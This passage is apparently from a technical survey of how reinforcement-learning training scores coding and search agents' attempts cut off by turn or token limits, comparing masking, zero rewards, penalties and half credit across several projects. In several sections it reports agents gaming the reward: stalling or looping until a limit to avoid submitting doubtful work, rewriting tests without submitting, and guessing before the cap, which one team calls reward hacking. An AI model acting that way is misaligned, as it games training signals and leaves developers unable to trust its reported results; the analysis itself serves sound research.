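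Two other methods try to limit the damage from bad predictions. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes that the value just after a cutoff equals the critic's last prediction. Without discounting, the cutoff then counts neither for nor against the agent, though that prediction may be wrong. *FOCUS* (2026) runs extra continuations from selected points in an attempt and uses the results to correct the critic. For the coding agent, that could mean letting a few copies continue from where a test run was interrupted to see how often they succeed. This uses some of the computing power that the cap was meant to save.

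### Predicting the outcome of stopped attempts

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) adds outcome predictions to GRPO without training a critic alongside the agent. Its system, Precog-RM, converts an agent's actions and the replies it receives into a point in a learned space. It then measures how close that point is to the average success and the average failure on the same task. If the estimated chance of either outcome passes a threshold, the software stops the attempt and uses the predicted outcome as the reward, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Otherwise, the attempt runs to its normal end.

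On customer-service tasks the predictor had not been trained on, a threshold of 0.9 stopped 45% of attempts, and 84% of those predictions were right. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 stopped more attempts but reduced accuracy to 74%. On simulated medical cases, accuracy was close to chance.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the customer-service tasks, with 16 attempts per group. The comparison attempts either came from the current training run or were generated beforehand by a larger model. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 20.8% of the test tasks.

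| Comparison attempts | Threshold | Attempts per group always run to the end | Computing saved | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard GRPO) | – | 16 | – | 35.0% |
| Current run | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Current run | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% |
| Collected beforehand | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
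| Collected beforehand | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Each result averages three training runs, with standard deviations of about two to six points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the most aggressive stopping lost nearly half of the improvement that standard training achieved. The agent can evidently learn from predicted rewards, but errors in the predictions accumulate.

Precog-RM stops attempts whose outcome looks clear. A turn cap stops the longest attempts however uncertain they are, so their outcomes may be harder to predict. Early stopping could also prevent training from crediting checks. If the software stops a coding agent as a predicted success just after it writes a fix, the agent never runs its final tests, so training can't credit them. This is an inference from how the method works, because Gill and colleagues measured success and compute use rather than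 checks.

### Telling the agent how many turns remain

Learning from final outcomes, as GRPO does, avoids the false values in the grid example, but it can't teach an agent to adapt to a deadline the agent doesn't know about. To test its work only when it has turns to spare, the agent has to know roughly how many remain.

Song and colleagues add a message to the environment's reply after every turn, giving the current step, the maximum and the number of steps remaining. They intend it to encourage planning and help the agent reach a workable solution sooner. During training, attempts gradually became longer and earned more reward. The team suggests that the agent was exploring and verifying its work more thoroughly. But the agent received the message throughout training, so the trend doesn't show what the message contributed.

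The message also covers only the turn limit. Training allowed 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 5,400 seconds per attempt, so an agent with 60 turns left could still run out of context while reading a test log.

In principle, an agent can count its own turns. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough information if the limit never changes, and a language model's history contains its earlier turns. But summarizing that history may remove them, and the agent also has to estimate how long a check will take. Suppose an agent tests only when it has turns to spare, but overestimates its remaining turns by three. If attempts finish at an even rate near the cap, its average reward on the harder tasks in the turn-cap example falls from 0.554 to 0.500, because some of its test runs hit the cap. If it overestimates by six, it does worse than an agent that never tests.

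*BAGEN* (2026) tests this kind of judgement by asking agents partway through a task whether they can finish within a token budget and how many more tokens they need. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models tend to underestimate how many tokens they need. An agent that does this could start a check without enough tokens left to finish it.

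Some messages also include instructions for handling the limit. In the shopping task used by Li and colleagues, the prompt gives the number of actions left and instructs the agent never to open a product's description, and to buy the first product it sees when fewer than three actions are left. Reading the description would let the agent check its choice, so the developers themselves ruled out a check in order to save actions.

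The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) shows the agent how many tokens remain after every step. Only tokens the agent writes count against the budget, so reading a long test log uses none of it. The prompt also includes an instruction to combine independent calls into one step, which would favour running several checks together.

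Nabi and colleagues tested whether budget messages help coding agents by giving an untrained agent short repair tasks with a token limit that allowed roughly two attempts at a fix. With no message, it solved 53.5% of the tasks. Announcing the budget raised this to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length raised it to 60.7%. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral message (58.0% against 58.7%). When the limit allowed about one attempt, success was 4.2 points lower with the budget announcement than with the irrelevant sentence.

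The experiment provides little evidence about checking, because the software tested every proposed fix automatically, so the agent never had to choose between running a test and submitting. The agent also had no training with these messages. Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to use them, and that agent should then check more when many turns remain and less near the limit. Comparing the average number of checks could miss this effect.

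## Rules for scoring attempts that were cut off

Most language-model teams score a cut-off attempt by a fixed rule instead of estimating how it would have ended. Some of these rules discourage testing, and others encourage it.

### One group under six rules

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at one bug. In three it submits a correct fix, which earns 1, and in three it submits a wrong one, which earns 0. The cap stops the other two attempts before the agent submits anything, although in one of them it had already written a correct fix and was still testing it.

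Developers can give the two cut-off attempts a reward of 0 or a penalty such as −1. They can mask them, which leaves their tokens out of the training update, and either count their zeros in the group mean or remove them from the group altogether. Or they can force a submission, which means grading whatever code exists when the limit stops the agent, for full or partial credit. The table gives each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean:

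| Rule for cut-off attempts | Group mean | Submitted, right (3) | Submitted, wrong (3) | Cut off with a correct fix (1) | Cut off without one (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Reward of −1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 | −1.125 |
| Masked, counted in the mean | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | no update | no update |
| Removed from the group | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | no update | no update |
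| Forced submission, full credit | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Forced submission, half credit | 0.4375 | +0.5625 | −0.4375 | +0.0625 | −0.4375 |

The attempt with the correct but unsubmitted fix scores from −1.125 to +0.5, although the agent did the same thing in every row.

### Zero rewards and penalties

If a cut-off attempt receives a reward of 0, it scores the same as a wrong submission. An agent near the limit therefore loses nothing by submitting a guess, and it gains if the guess is right. If a cut-off attempt receives −1, even a submission that is certain to be wrong scores one point higher than not submitting.

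In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) express the average reward under the zero rule as the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those attempts. An agent can raise this reward by finishing more often, without getting better at the task. The break-even condition for turn caps involves the same trade-off.

*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025) uses the −1 rule for an agent that answers questions by searching through old conversations. A submitted answer earns between 0 and 1, and an attempt that reaches 20 turns without an answer earns −1. The team wants the agent to learn to stop searching once it has enough information.

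A penalty this large can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose six of eight attempts at a hard question submit a wrong answer and earn 0, while the other two are cut off and earn −1. The group mean is −0.25, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.25, and the model learns to submit a wrong answer before the limit. If being cut off also earned 0, every advantage in the group would be zero.

On easy tasks, standard GRPO strengthens the penalty for being cut off, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this inflates the advantages in groups that are nearly unanimous. If seven attempts succeed and the limit stops the eighth, a reward of 0 gives the cut-off attempt an advantage of about −2.6. In an evenly split group, it would get −1. An overlong test run can therefore lead to a larger penalty on a bug the agent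 nearly always fixes than on one it fixes half the time.

A milder penalty for cut-off attempts can have the opposite effect if finished attempts can score even lower. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely. A finished attempt earns a score between −1 and 1 for safety and helpfulness, minus 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning. An attempt stopped by the token limit earns −0.5, because the team considers an incomplete record too unreliable to grade. If the three wrong submissions in the example earned −1 each, their advantage would be −0.875, compared with −0.375 for the cut-off pair. An agent whose work will score either 1 or −1 then does better on average by submitting than by being cut off only if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. This may suit a safety agent, since doing nothing is often better than doing harm, but a coding agent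 could learn to stall on its worst attempts.

Developers can also start the penalty before the limit. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a response is longer than 16,384 tokens, DAPO also subtracts a penalty that rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer that ends halfway between those two lengths scores 0.5, and one that only just fits scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. A response that reaches the limit without an answer scores −2.

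Rechecking a calculation doesn't affect the reward before the penalty zone begins, but inside it, 400 tokens of rechecking lower the reward by about 0.098. Because a right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, the recheck has to raise the chance of a right answer by about 4.9 percentage points to make up for this. The gradual penalty lowers the reward for extra length even in responses that still finish, whereas a penalty only at the limit scores a response that just fits the same way as a short one.

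*Long-MDR* subtracts 0.10 from an unsuccessful attempt if a reasoning turn uses up its token allowance without producing a tool call or a correct answer. The reward can't fall below 0, so the penalty affects only attempts that earned partial credit. Another term subtracts 0.10 for repeating or nearly repeating a search, even when the final answer is right. Any attempt that makes two tool calls in one turn earns 0. An agent that searches again to confirm a finding may therefore lose 0.10, and it can't save turns by running several searches at once.

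### Masking

*DAPO* also describes a masking rule, called overlong filtering, that leaves cut-off responses out of the update, on the grounds that a penalty can discourage sound reasoning merely because it was long. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a web-research agent and mask "void" attempts, in which the agent exceeds its turn or token limit without giving a valid answer. These make up about 10–15% of attempts, and the team still counts them when calculating the advantages of the others.

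Counting masked attempts in the group mean preserves some pressure to finish. In the group of eight, the two zeros lower the mean, so the six submitted attempts have an average advantage of +0.125, while the two cut-off attempts get no update. If the cut-off attempts are scored 0 and not masked, the average advantage is +0.125 for submitted attempts and −0.375 for cut-off ones. Masking therefore reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.125. If developers also remove the cut-off attempts from the mean, the submitted attempts have an average advantage of zero and there is no gap.

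Either form of masking can make it safer to keep going than to submit doubtful work. Suppose the agent has a fix with a 30% chance of being right. If cut-off attempts still count toward the group mean and that mean is 0.375, submitting the fix has an expected advantage of −0.075, while hitting the limit has an advantage of zero. If cut-off attempts are removed from the group, the mean rises to 0.5 and submitting has an expected advantage of −0.2. Training favours submitting a fix only when its chance of being right is above the group mean. The agent could test and repair the fix, but it could also repeat commands until it hits the limit.

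He et al. compared both forms of masking. When they removed cut-off attempts from the group, the share of cut-off attempts rose during training, which they call a form of reward hacking.

Removing cut-off attempts also discards information. If four attempts at a task succeed and the limit stops the other four, only the successes remain, and their advantages are all zero. If the masked attempts still count in the mean, each success has an advantage of +0.5.

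*SWE-Ladder* (2026), a method for training software-repair agents, includes a −0.2 reward term that applies only when the agent ends the attempt voluntarily. Where the term applies, the same work scores 0.2 higher if the limit stops the agent than if the agent stops itself, which is the opposite of how a cut-off penalty works.

Masking is easier to justify when a failure has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. Song and colleagues mask attempts that fail because of a server error or because the software container does not start. Masking these failures gives the agent no reason to be more or less thorough.

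### Grading the unfinished work

When Song and colleagues graded the code from attempts that ran out of time, turns or tokens, they found that about 24% had already resolved the issue. Their training system therefore submits the current code automatically and multiplies its reward by 0.5, rather than masking the attempt. On average, such an attempt would earn about 0.12 instead of 0.

If attempts that were cut off get half credit, an agent still does better by submitting in time. A fix with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.60 on average if submitted and 0.30 if the limit stops the agent first. A check that is certain to run into the limit therefore has to more than double the chance of a correct fix to be worthwhile. Any improvement would justify the check if these attempts got full credit, and none would if they got a reward of 0.

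Half credit discourages long attempts on easy tasks and encourages correct ones on hard tasks. A correct fix that the agent didn't submit earns 0.5, so its advantage is positive only if the group mean is below 0.5. If the same two cut-off attempts occur on an easier bug, where five submissions are right and one is wrong, the group mean is 0.6875 and the unsubmitted correct fix gets an advantage of −0.1875. On a harder bug, with one right submission and five wrong ones, the mean is 0.1875 and the same attempt gets +0.3125.

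*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on training a family of agent models, makes a similar distinction. Its length penalty applies only to tasks on which more than a set share of the group's attempts succeed, and only to successful attempts that are long compared with the group's other successes. The stated reason is to leave room for exploration on difficult tasks.

Giving full credit to attempts that were cut off removes the penalty for being cut off, but also the reason to submit. An agent with a correct fix can keep testing until the cap stops it and still earn the same reward. The extra testing uses more computing power, and the cap might stop the agent halfway through an edit that has temporarily broken the code. Itemized grading, as used in KLong, the system that reproduces research papers, avoids some of this problem because one broken part doesn't have to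 reduce the whole reward to zero.

Forced submission also works only if there is something to grade, and a search agent may have no answer until the last turn. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the agent uses one tool to save its chosen changes to a patch file and a separate command to submit them. If the agent reaches the limit after saving the patch but before submitting it, a developer could grade the file automatically without guessing which edits the agent meant to keep.

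### How the rules change the value of a test run

The scoring rule can reverse the result of the earlier turn-cap example. On the harder tasks, 80% of attempts finish under the cap without tests and 62% finish with them, and testing raises the success rate of finished attempts from 60% to 72%. Suppose half of a large group of attempts runs the tests and half skips them. When the cap interrupts a test run, the fix is already written and has a 60% chance of being right. The 20% of attempts that would exceed the cap even without tests contain nothing that would pass.

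| Rule for cut-off attempts | Expected advantage of testing minus that of skipping |
|---|---|
| Reward of −1 | −0.214 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.034 |
| Forced submission, half credit | +0.020 |
| Masked, counted in the mean | +0.050 |
| Forced submission, full credit | +0.074 |
| Removed from the group | +0.084 |

The agent, tasks and tests are the same in every row. A reward of 0 for a cut-off attempt slightly discourages testing, and a reward of −1 discourages it about six times as strongly. The other four rules encourage testing. With forced submission, testing is worthwhile on these tasks if a correct unsubmitted fix earns more than about 0.31.

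Removing cut-off attempts gives testing its largest advantage because it ignores how many attempts the tests push past the cap. Training would then favour even a test so slow that 99% of attempts ran past the cap, as long as the remaining 1% were more accurate than finished attempts that skipped the test. Forced submission avoids this mistake because interrupted attempts still earn rewards based on the quality of their work.

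### Dividing the update by length

After calculating the advantages, standard GRPO divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length in tokens. Two attempts with the same advantage then have the same total weight, but each token in the longer one has less. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument about negative advantages, which longer attempts spread over more tokens.

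In the group of eight, a correct submission has an advantage of +0.625 under the zero rule. Each token in a correct submission of 20,000 tokens gets half as much encouragement as each token in one of 10,000. Likewise, each token in a wrong submission of 20,000 tokens gets half as much discouragement as each token in one of 10,000.

Zeng and colleagues count only the tokens that the model writes. A test run with a short command and an 8,000-token log therefore hardly changes the divisor, while a check done through long written reasoning changes it much more.

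The effect on a single check is usually modest. Suppose an agent has a fix with a 60% chance of being right. It can submit on turn 41, or test for six turns and submit on turn 47, and it writes the same amount on every turn. If the group mean is 0.30, the tests have to raise that chance by about 4.4 percentage points before training reinforces starting them as strongly as submitting immediately. If the group mean is 0.80, submitting the fix has a negative expected advantage, and a longer attempt spreads that penalty over more tokens, so training favours even a useless test run over submitting immediately.

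Unlike discounting, length normalization has no effect in groups where every attempt succeeds, because every advantage is zero and stays zero when divided by length.

Many developers have changed the divisor. *DAPO* and He and colleagues average over all tokens together, so every token has the same weight. Song and colleagues divide by a fixed constant, which also keeps an attempt's length from changing the weight of its tokens. *MiMo-V2.6* averages within each task's group of attempts, partly to keep responses from growing too quickly. Tokens within a group then have equal weight, but each counts for less if the group has many long attempts. *Long-MDR* still averages within each attempt, so that a long attempt doesn't influence the update more just because it has more tokens.

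Removing length normalization can make a zero reward for cut-off attempts more harmful to long work. Suppose the model writes 20,000 tokens in each of the six submitted attempts and 60,000 in each of the two cut-off attempts. If training averages over the tokens in each attempt, the cut-off pair accounts for 40% of the negative weight in the update. If every token has equal weight, the pair accounts for two thirds. A developer who removes length normalization to keep wrong answers from getting longer may also need to change the rule for cut-off attempts.

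### Dropping slow attempts

In Yang and colleagues' terminal-agent training, the slowest 9% of attempts are left out even if they would have finished within every limit. These attempts get no reward, so the effect is more like removing them from the group than giving them a reward of 0.

Suppose two of eight attempts are slow because the agent is running tests, and both would have ended in a correct submission. Of the other six, three are right and three are wrong. If training waits for all eight, the mean reward is 0.625 and each slow attempt gets an advantage of +0.375. If the system drops the slow attempts, they contribute nothing to the update. This doesn't discourage testing, but it removes two examples that would have encouraged it. If both slow attempts had been wrong, each would have received −0.375, and dropping them would have removed that penalty.

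The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether slow attempts are better or worse than quick ones at the same task. If thorough attempts are slower and more often right, the batch contains too few of them. If most slow attempts are stuck in loops, dropping them mainly weakens the training pressure against looping.

*MiMo-V2.6* uses a method called partial rollout to avoid discarding unfinished work. When a training batch is full, the system pauses the attempts that are still running, updates the model, and then resumes them for a later batch. After the update, the system has to process each paused attempt's earlier text again, which uses some of the computing power the method saves. A resumed attempt can contain text from several versions of the model, so the developers limit how old that text may be.

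Pausing doesn't remove the bias toward quick attempts at the start of a run, because shorter attempts still finish first and are overrepresented in the first batch. The team therefore adds completed groups from earlier runs for some of the slow tasks. It also starts extra attempts at slow tasks in advance, since the average time per attempt varied by a factor of 66 across the 25 data sources it measured. This keeps the mix of tasks close to the intended one, but the batch can still contain too few of the slow attempts at each task.

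## Training runs that compared the scoring rules

In the harder-task example, masking cut-off attempts and giving half credit for unfinished work both encourage testing. In actual training, half credit has coincided with stability in two projects, while masking has stabilized some runs and failed in another. The results conflict most clearly between two coding agents, DeepSWE and SWE-Master.

### The same mask with opposite results

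Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that the company and a team called Agentica built by training the open model Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone. The agent made eight attempts at each of about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of repair tasks drawn from the commit histories of real projects. A patch earned 1 if it passed a sample of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The developers masked every attempt that filled the context window, reached the turn cap or exceeded a 20-minute limit. Over 200 training steps, the agent's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

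The team's main argument for the mask is that an agent can write a correct patch without recognizing it, then edit unrelated files until a limit stops it. If the patch still passes, rewarding the attempt also reinforces the aimless editing. Rewarding only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work until it is confident. The team also wanted the agent to think less on each turn and take more turns.

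In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the mask prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. With the mask on, the agent took more turns as training went on, and its responses became shorter. Neither curve shows how many tests the agent ran, so the claim that masking encourages rigorous testing is a possible explanation rather than a measured result.

The runs without the mask probably gave full credit for unfinished work. The argument about aimless editing suggests this, because a cut-off attempt can reinforce such editing only if its patch earns a reward without being submitted.

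Song and colleagues tried DeepSWE's masking rule on SWE-Master, giving cut-off attempts a reward of 0 and leaving their tokens out of the update. Reward fell steadily until training collapsed. When they instead graded the unfinished code for half credit, both reward and the number of turns rose. In evaluations before and after reinforcement learning, the agent's average number of turns rose from 93.6 to 111.2 and its solve rate from 57.8% to 61.4%.

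The successful run both removed the mask and graded unfinished work, and either change alone might have been enough for it to succeed. About 24% of the cut-off attempts contained a correct fix, so grading them gave the agent more successes to learn from. Removing the mask let training discourage the other 76%.

It isn't clear whether SWE-Master's earlier collapse, in which the agent kept rewriting tests without submitting, happened in this masked run or in a separate run without a mask. If the runs were separate, both failures occurred without grading, so the mask itself would be a less likely cause.

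### Explanations for the collapse

Song and colleagues attribute the conflict to the starting models and the data. DeepSWE began with a model that had no extra fine-tuning on coding attempts, and trained only on R2E-Gym. For SWE-Master, they started with a model they had already fine-tuned on long coding attempts. Its training tasks followed the same mixture as the fine-tuning data, about a fifth of which came from R2E-Gym.

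The mixture does seem somewhat harder. When stronger models made between 3 and 12 attempts at each task, they solved 71% of the R2E-Gym tasks at least once. They solved 65% of the tasks in SWE-rebench, the largest part of the mixture, and 44% of those in SWE-Gym.

Some of Together AI's unsuccessful experiments support this explanation. In one, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on attempts by Claude models and then applied reinforcement learning, but performance had not improved after 100 iterations. Training on SWE-Gym or SWE-smith also brought little improvement. However, these runs stagnated rather than collapsed. On those two collections, the agent often failed every attempt at a task, which leaves it nothing to learn from, whether or not training masks the cut-off attempts.

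Another possible explanation is that masking made it safer to keep testing than to submit. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) warn of this problem in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter coding agent at the company Nebius and found that overlong attempts were often stuck in repetitive loops. Masking discards the examples that would teach the agent to stop looping, so loops can become more common. They base this warning on experience and give no figures from a controlled comparison.

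In SWE-Master, average reward was about 0.35 early in training, and a fix in a cut-off attempt had about a 24% chance of being right. Submitting such a fix would have had an expected advantage of about −0.11, compared with 0 for running into the limit under the mask, so the agent could have had an incentive to keep working until it was cut off. With half credit, the same fix earns 0.24 on average if the agent submits it and 0.12 if the limit stops the agent first, so submitting is better.

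This estimate treats all tasks as one group, but training compares attempts at the same task. If most cutoffs happened on hard bugs, where the group's average reward was below 0.24, submitting would have been better even with the mask. Song and colleagues also present longer attempts as a benefit of half credit over masking, which would be odd if the masked agent had been reaching the cap more and more often.

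The share of cut-off attempts in the masked run would help distinguish between the explanations. If stalling caused the collapse, that share should have risen before reward fell, especially on tasks where the agent's unsubmitted fixes were less reliable than its average submission. Training both starting models on both sets of tasks, always with the mask, would show how much the model and the tasks each matter. Another run could grade unfinished work and count the grades in the group mean, but still mask the tokens. If that run also collapsed, grading alone would not be enough to make masking safe.

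Both explanations could be partly right. Fine-tuning on long, careful attempts may have made the model less confident in its fixes, and a less confident model would be more likely to keep testing when masking makes that safe.

### A run that collapsed without the mask

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, got the opposite result from SWE-Master. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair scientific simulation code, with a prompt that named the file and line of each defect. The reward ranged from 0 to 1 according to how well the repaired code reproduced the reference results. An attempt that ran out of turns or tokens generally earned 0.

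They compared a run that included cut-off attempts in the update with one that masked them but still counted their rewards in the group mean:

| | Unmasked, start | Unmasked, end | Masked, start | Masked, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.339 | 0.078 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 | 327 | 1,095 | 1,165 |
| Turns per attempt | 34.9 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 24.1 |
| Attempts cut off | 29% | 39% | 28.9% | 2.3% |

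The unmasked run, which gave a reward of 0 to attempts that ran out of budget, reached a peak reward of 0.573 before it collapsed. The agent went from writing roughly 39,000 tokens per attempt to 16,000, but it did this by writing less on each turn, and it took more turns.

Geng and colleagues describe a cycle in which shorter turns caused more attempts to hit the turn cap, and the resulting penalties pushed the agent toward even shorter turns. The update discouraged every token in a cut-off attempt, including any useful reasoning. Their training also gave every token equal weight, so the longest attempts had the most influence.

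Settings other than the mask may also have differed between the runs and contributed to the unmasked run's collapse. The masked runs had a cap of 50 turns. If the unmasked run had the same cap, its average of 49.5 turns would mean that nearly every attempt ended at or just below the cap, which is hard to reconcile with a cutoff rate of 39%. The team also switched off a separate length penalty after finding that 119 of the 142 attempts it penalized had already failed.

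Masking worked with both of the team's simulators, so it evidently doesn't always teach an agent to stall. On plasma-physics code, the share of attempts cut off fell from 39.5% in the first five training steps to 6.6% in the last five, and reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857. On ocean-chemistry code, cutoffs fell from 34.1% to 23.8% and held-out reward rose from 0.286 to 0.571.

One reason may be that finishing raised scores more in these tasks. At the start of the plasma-physics run, finished attempts averaged 0.683, compared with 0.427 for all attempts, an average advantage of about +0.26. For SWE-Master, a rough estimate of the advantage is only +0.09, assuming that 20% of attempts were cut off and scored 0. Geng and colleagues' agent probably also risked less by submitting, because its prompts located the defect and imperfect repairs received partial credit.

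Like DeepSWE's agent, theirs started without fine-tuning on worked examples, which fits Song and colleagues' explanation that the starting model matters. But its tasks were easier in one respect, because it didn't have to find the defect. The result is therefore compatible with either explanation of SWE-Master's collapse.

The three teams compared masking with different alternatives. Masking did better than what was probably full credit in DeepSWE and better than a reward of 0 in ScienceIDE, but worse than half credit in SWE-Master. These results are consistent with half credit generally being the best of the four rules, but that ranking is speculative because the models and tasks differed. It also wouldn't explain why masking alone was enough for DeepSWE but not for SWE-Master.

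Turn counts are a poor guide to whether training is going well. In DeepSWE's masked run, the agent took more turns and thought less on each, which the team considered an improvement. ScienceIDE's unmasked agent changed in the same way while its reward collapsed. Its masked agent took fewer turns, wrote about as much on each and succeeded more often. An agent that takes more turns may be running more tests, but it may also be splitting the same work into smaller pieces or failing to finish.

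### Masking only some of the long attempts

A mask can also depend on what an overlong attempt contains. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on models trained to write code, varied the share of overlong responses that the mask covered. Masking more of them made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% sped up this growth almost as much as masking all of them. Responses also became less varied.

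When the researchers masked every overlong response, performance rose quickly and then declined. Training was steadier and the final result was better when they masked only overlong responses that had no wrong answer and no repetition. Wrong or repetitive responses stayed in the update, so training could discourage them.

The results concern response length, not turns of tool use, so they don't directly explain SWE-Master's collapse. But growth toward the limit would be expected if masking made long responses safer. A similar condition could keep an agent's repeated test-writing loops in the update while excluding an attempt that ran out of turns during a useful test. Developers would need a reliable way to distinguish the two, since rerunning a test after an edit is often sensible.

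He and colleagues found that removing cut-off answers from the group led to more cutoffs on single-answer mathematics problems. The model called no tools, so the extra length was written reasoning, and the result is weak evidence about test runs.

*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes a small agent for long searches. The agent's training excludes very long failures because the source of the error is hard to identify. It also excludes very short successes. These usually come from easy tasks and enter the update sooner because they finish faster, so the model could overfit to simple patterns.

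This rule keeps long successes in the update but drops very long failures. Training can therefore encourage very long attempts but not discourage them, whether they contain careful verification or pointless searching. The rule also drops the shortest successes, including those in which the agent did little or no checking. On tasks that do not need checking, those may be the best examples of efficient work.

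### Half credit alongside a length penalty

FrogNano's training uses the same credit for unfinished work as SWE-Master. Kim and colleagues give 0.5 to an attempt that has already solved the task when it reaches a limit on turns, context, time or tokens per turn. They give unsuccessful attempts 0 and switch off masking for cut-off attempts.

FrogNano's explicit length penalty applies only to successful attempts that finish. An agent that has a correct fix but runs into a limit gets half credit, so if the penalty exceeds 0.5, the agent earns more by running into a limit than by submitting. For example, if the penalty strength α were 0.25, this would happen once a finished attempt used more than about 7.4 times the number of tokens allowed without a penalty.

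The team tested the starting model and the model from each round on SWE-bench Verified, always with a cap of 150 turns and a context of 131,000 tokens:

| Model | Average steps | Tokens written | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 11,000 | 39.4% |
| After round 1 | 20.1 | 12,000 | 48.2% |
| After round 2 | 30.2 | 16,300 | 53.4% |
| After round 3 | 33.7 | 13,200 | 58.3% |
| After round 4 | 43.4 | 14,700 | 58.6% |
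| After round 5 | 62.9 | 19,300 | 61.6% |

Attempts became much shorter in the first round, although half credit was already in use, and then grew longer in every later round. They grew most in the fifth, when the team doubled the training turn cap and context limit and also gave the agent harder, more varied tasks. In the third round, when the length penalty began, the agent wrote less but took slightly more steps.

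Solve rates rose throughout, so half credit without masking is compatible with stable training over several rounds. FrogNano had no matching run with masking or a reward of 0, so its results can't show how much the half credit contributed. Its length penalty, changing tasks and higher limits could all have affected how long the agent worked.

Golubev and colleagues used an explicit penalty on turns. An attempt lost reward for every turn after the tenth, and the total loss reached 1 at the cap. They trained first with a cap of 40 turns and then with a cap of 80, which reduced the penalty per turn from 1/30 to 1/70.

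For an agent past its tenth turn, a six-turn test run lowers the reward by 0.20 with the first cap and by about 0.086 with the second. Because a correct patch earns 1 more than a wrong one, the tests have to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points in the first stage and 8.6 in the second to be worthwhile. Even if every attempt finished within the cap, the running example's test run, which adds 12 points, would be worthwhile only in the second stage. The agent's prompt, however, included an instruction, described as important, to rerun its reproduction script after a fix.

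In the second stage, the agent took many more steps on a fixed set of 50 issues and submitted its work more often. Its solve rate on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. The team had also doubled the context limit and selected harder training tasks, so the change can't be attributed to the weaker penalty alone. On newer issues from SWE-rebench, the solve rate hardly changed, from 36.5% to 35.0% for May and from 31.2% to 31.7% for June.

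## Whether trained agents check their work less

A few teams have counted how often their agents check their work. The clearest decline is in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, where agents ran about half as many tests in their second pass through the training tasks as in their first. In two other coding projects with much looser limits, agents checked their work more after training.

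### Test runs under a 60-turn cap

Tang and colleagues took their model through 1,058 repair tasks twice. Each pass, or epoch, consisted of 23 updates. They counted test runs per attempt over the first ten updates of each epoch:

| Training run | First epoch | Second epoch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| GRPO with written repair advice | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
| Repair advice, testing tools and reminders | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

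A second model wrote the advice, which explains when and why a repair strategy applies without naming any code. In the third run, the agent also had a command for running a focused check. When it had 30, 12 and 5 turns left, it got reminders to save time for a check and for submission. Testing still fell furthest in this run. The comparison is a little uneven because the team was still adding the tools during the first epoch. The reminders also included an instruction to narrow the investigation, which may have discouraged some tests.

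Each average for plain GRPO covers 3,680 attempts, so chance differences between attempts can't explain a drop of this size. But the team trained each configuration only once, and another run with the same settings might have given a different result. They present the counts as descriptive and don't claim to have found the cause of the drop.

Attempts under plain GRPO averaged 52 of the 60 allowed turns but only about 32,000 of the 65,536 allowed tokens, so any pressure probably came from the turn cap rather than the context cutoff. With repair advice, attempts averaged 48 turns, leaving 12 to spare instead of eight. If the turn cap had caused the decline in testing, testing should have fallen less with repair advice, but it fell by almost the same share in both runs.

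How cut-off attempts were scored also counts against the simplest version of the cap explanation. Tang and colleagues count an attempt as usable for an update only if no limit cut it off, which suggests that they masked the others. In the harder-task example, both forms of masking encourage testing, while a reward of 0 for cut-off attempts discourages it.

### Four explanations

The decline could reflect fewer redundant tests, better first fixes, noisy credit or pressure from the cap. Each makes different predictions:

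| Explanation | Tests with few turns left | Tests on hard tasks | Success after training with a higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer redundant tests | Fall no more than earlier tests | Useful tests remain | About the same |
| Better first fixes | Fall no more than earlier tests | Fall least, because first fixes still fail | About the same |
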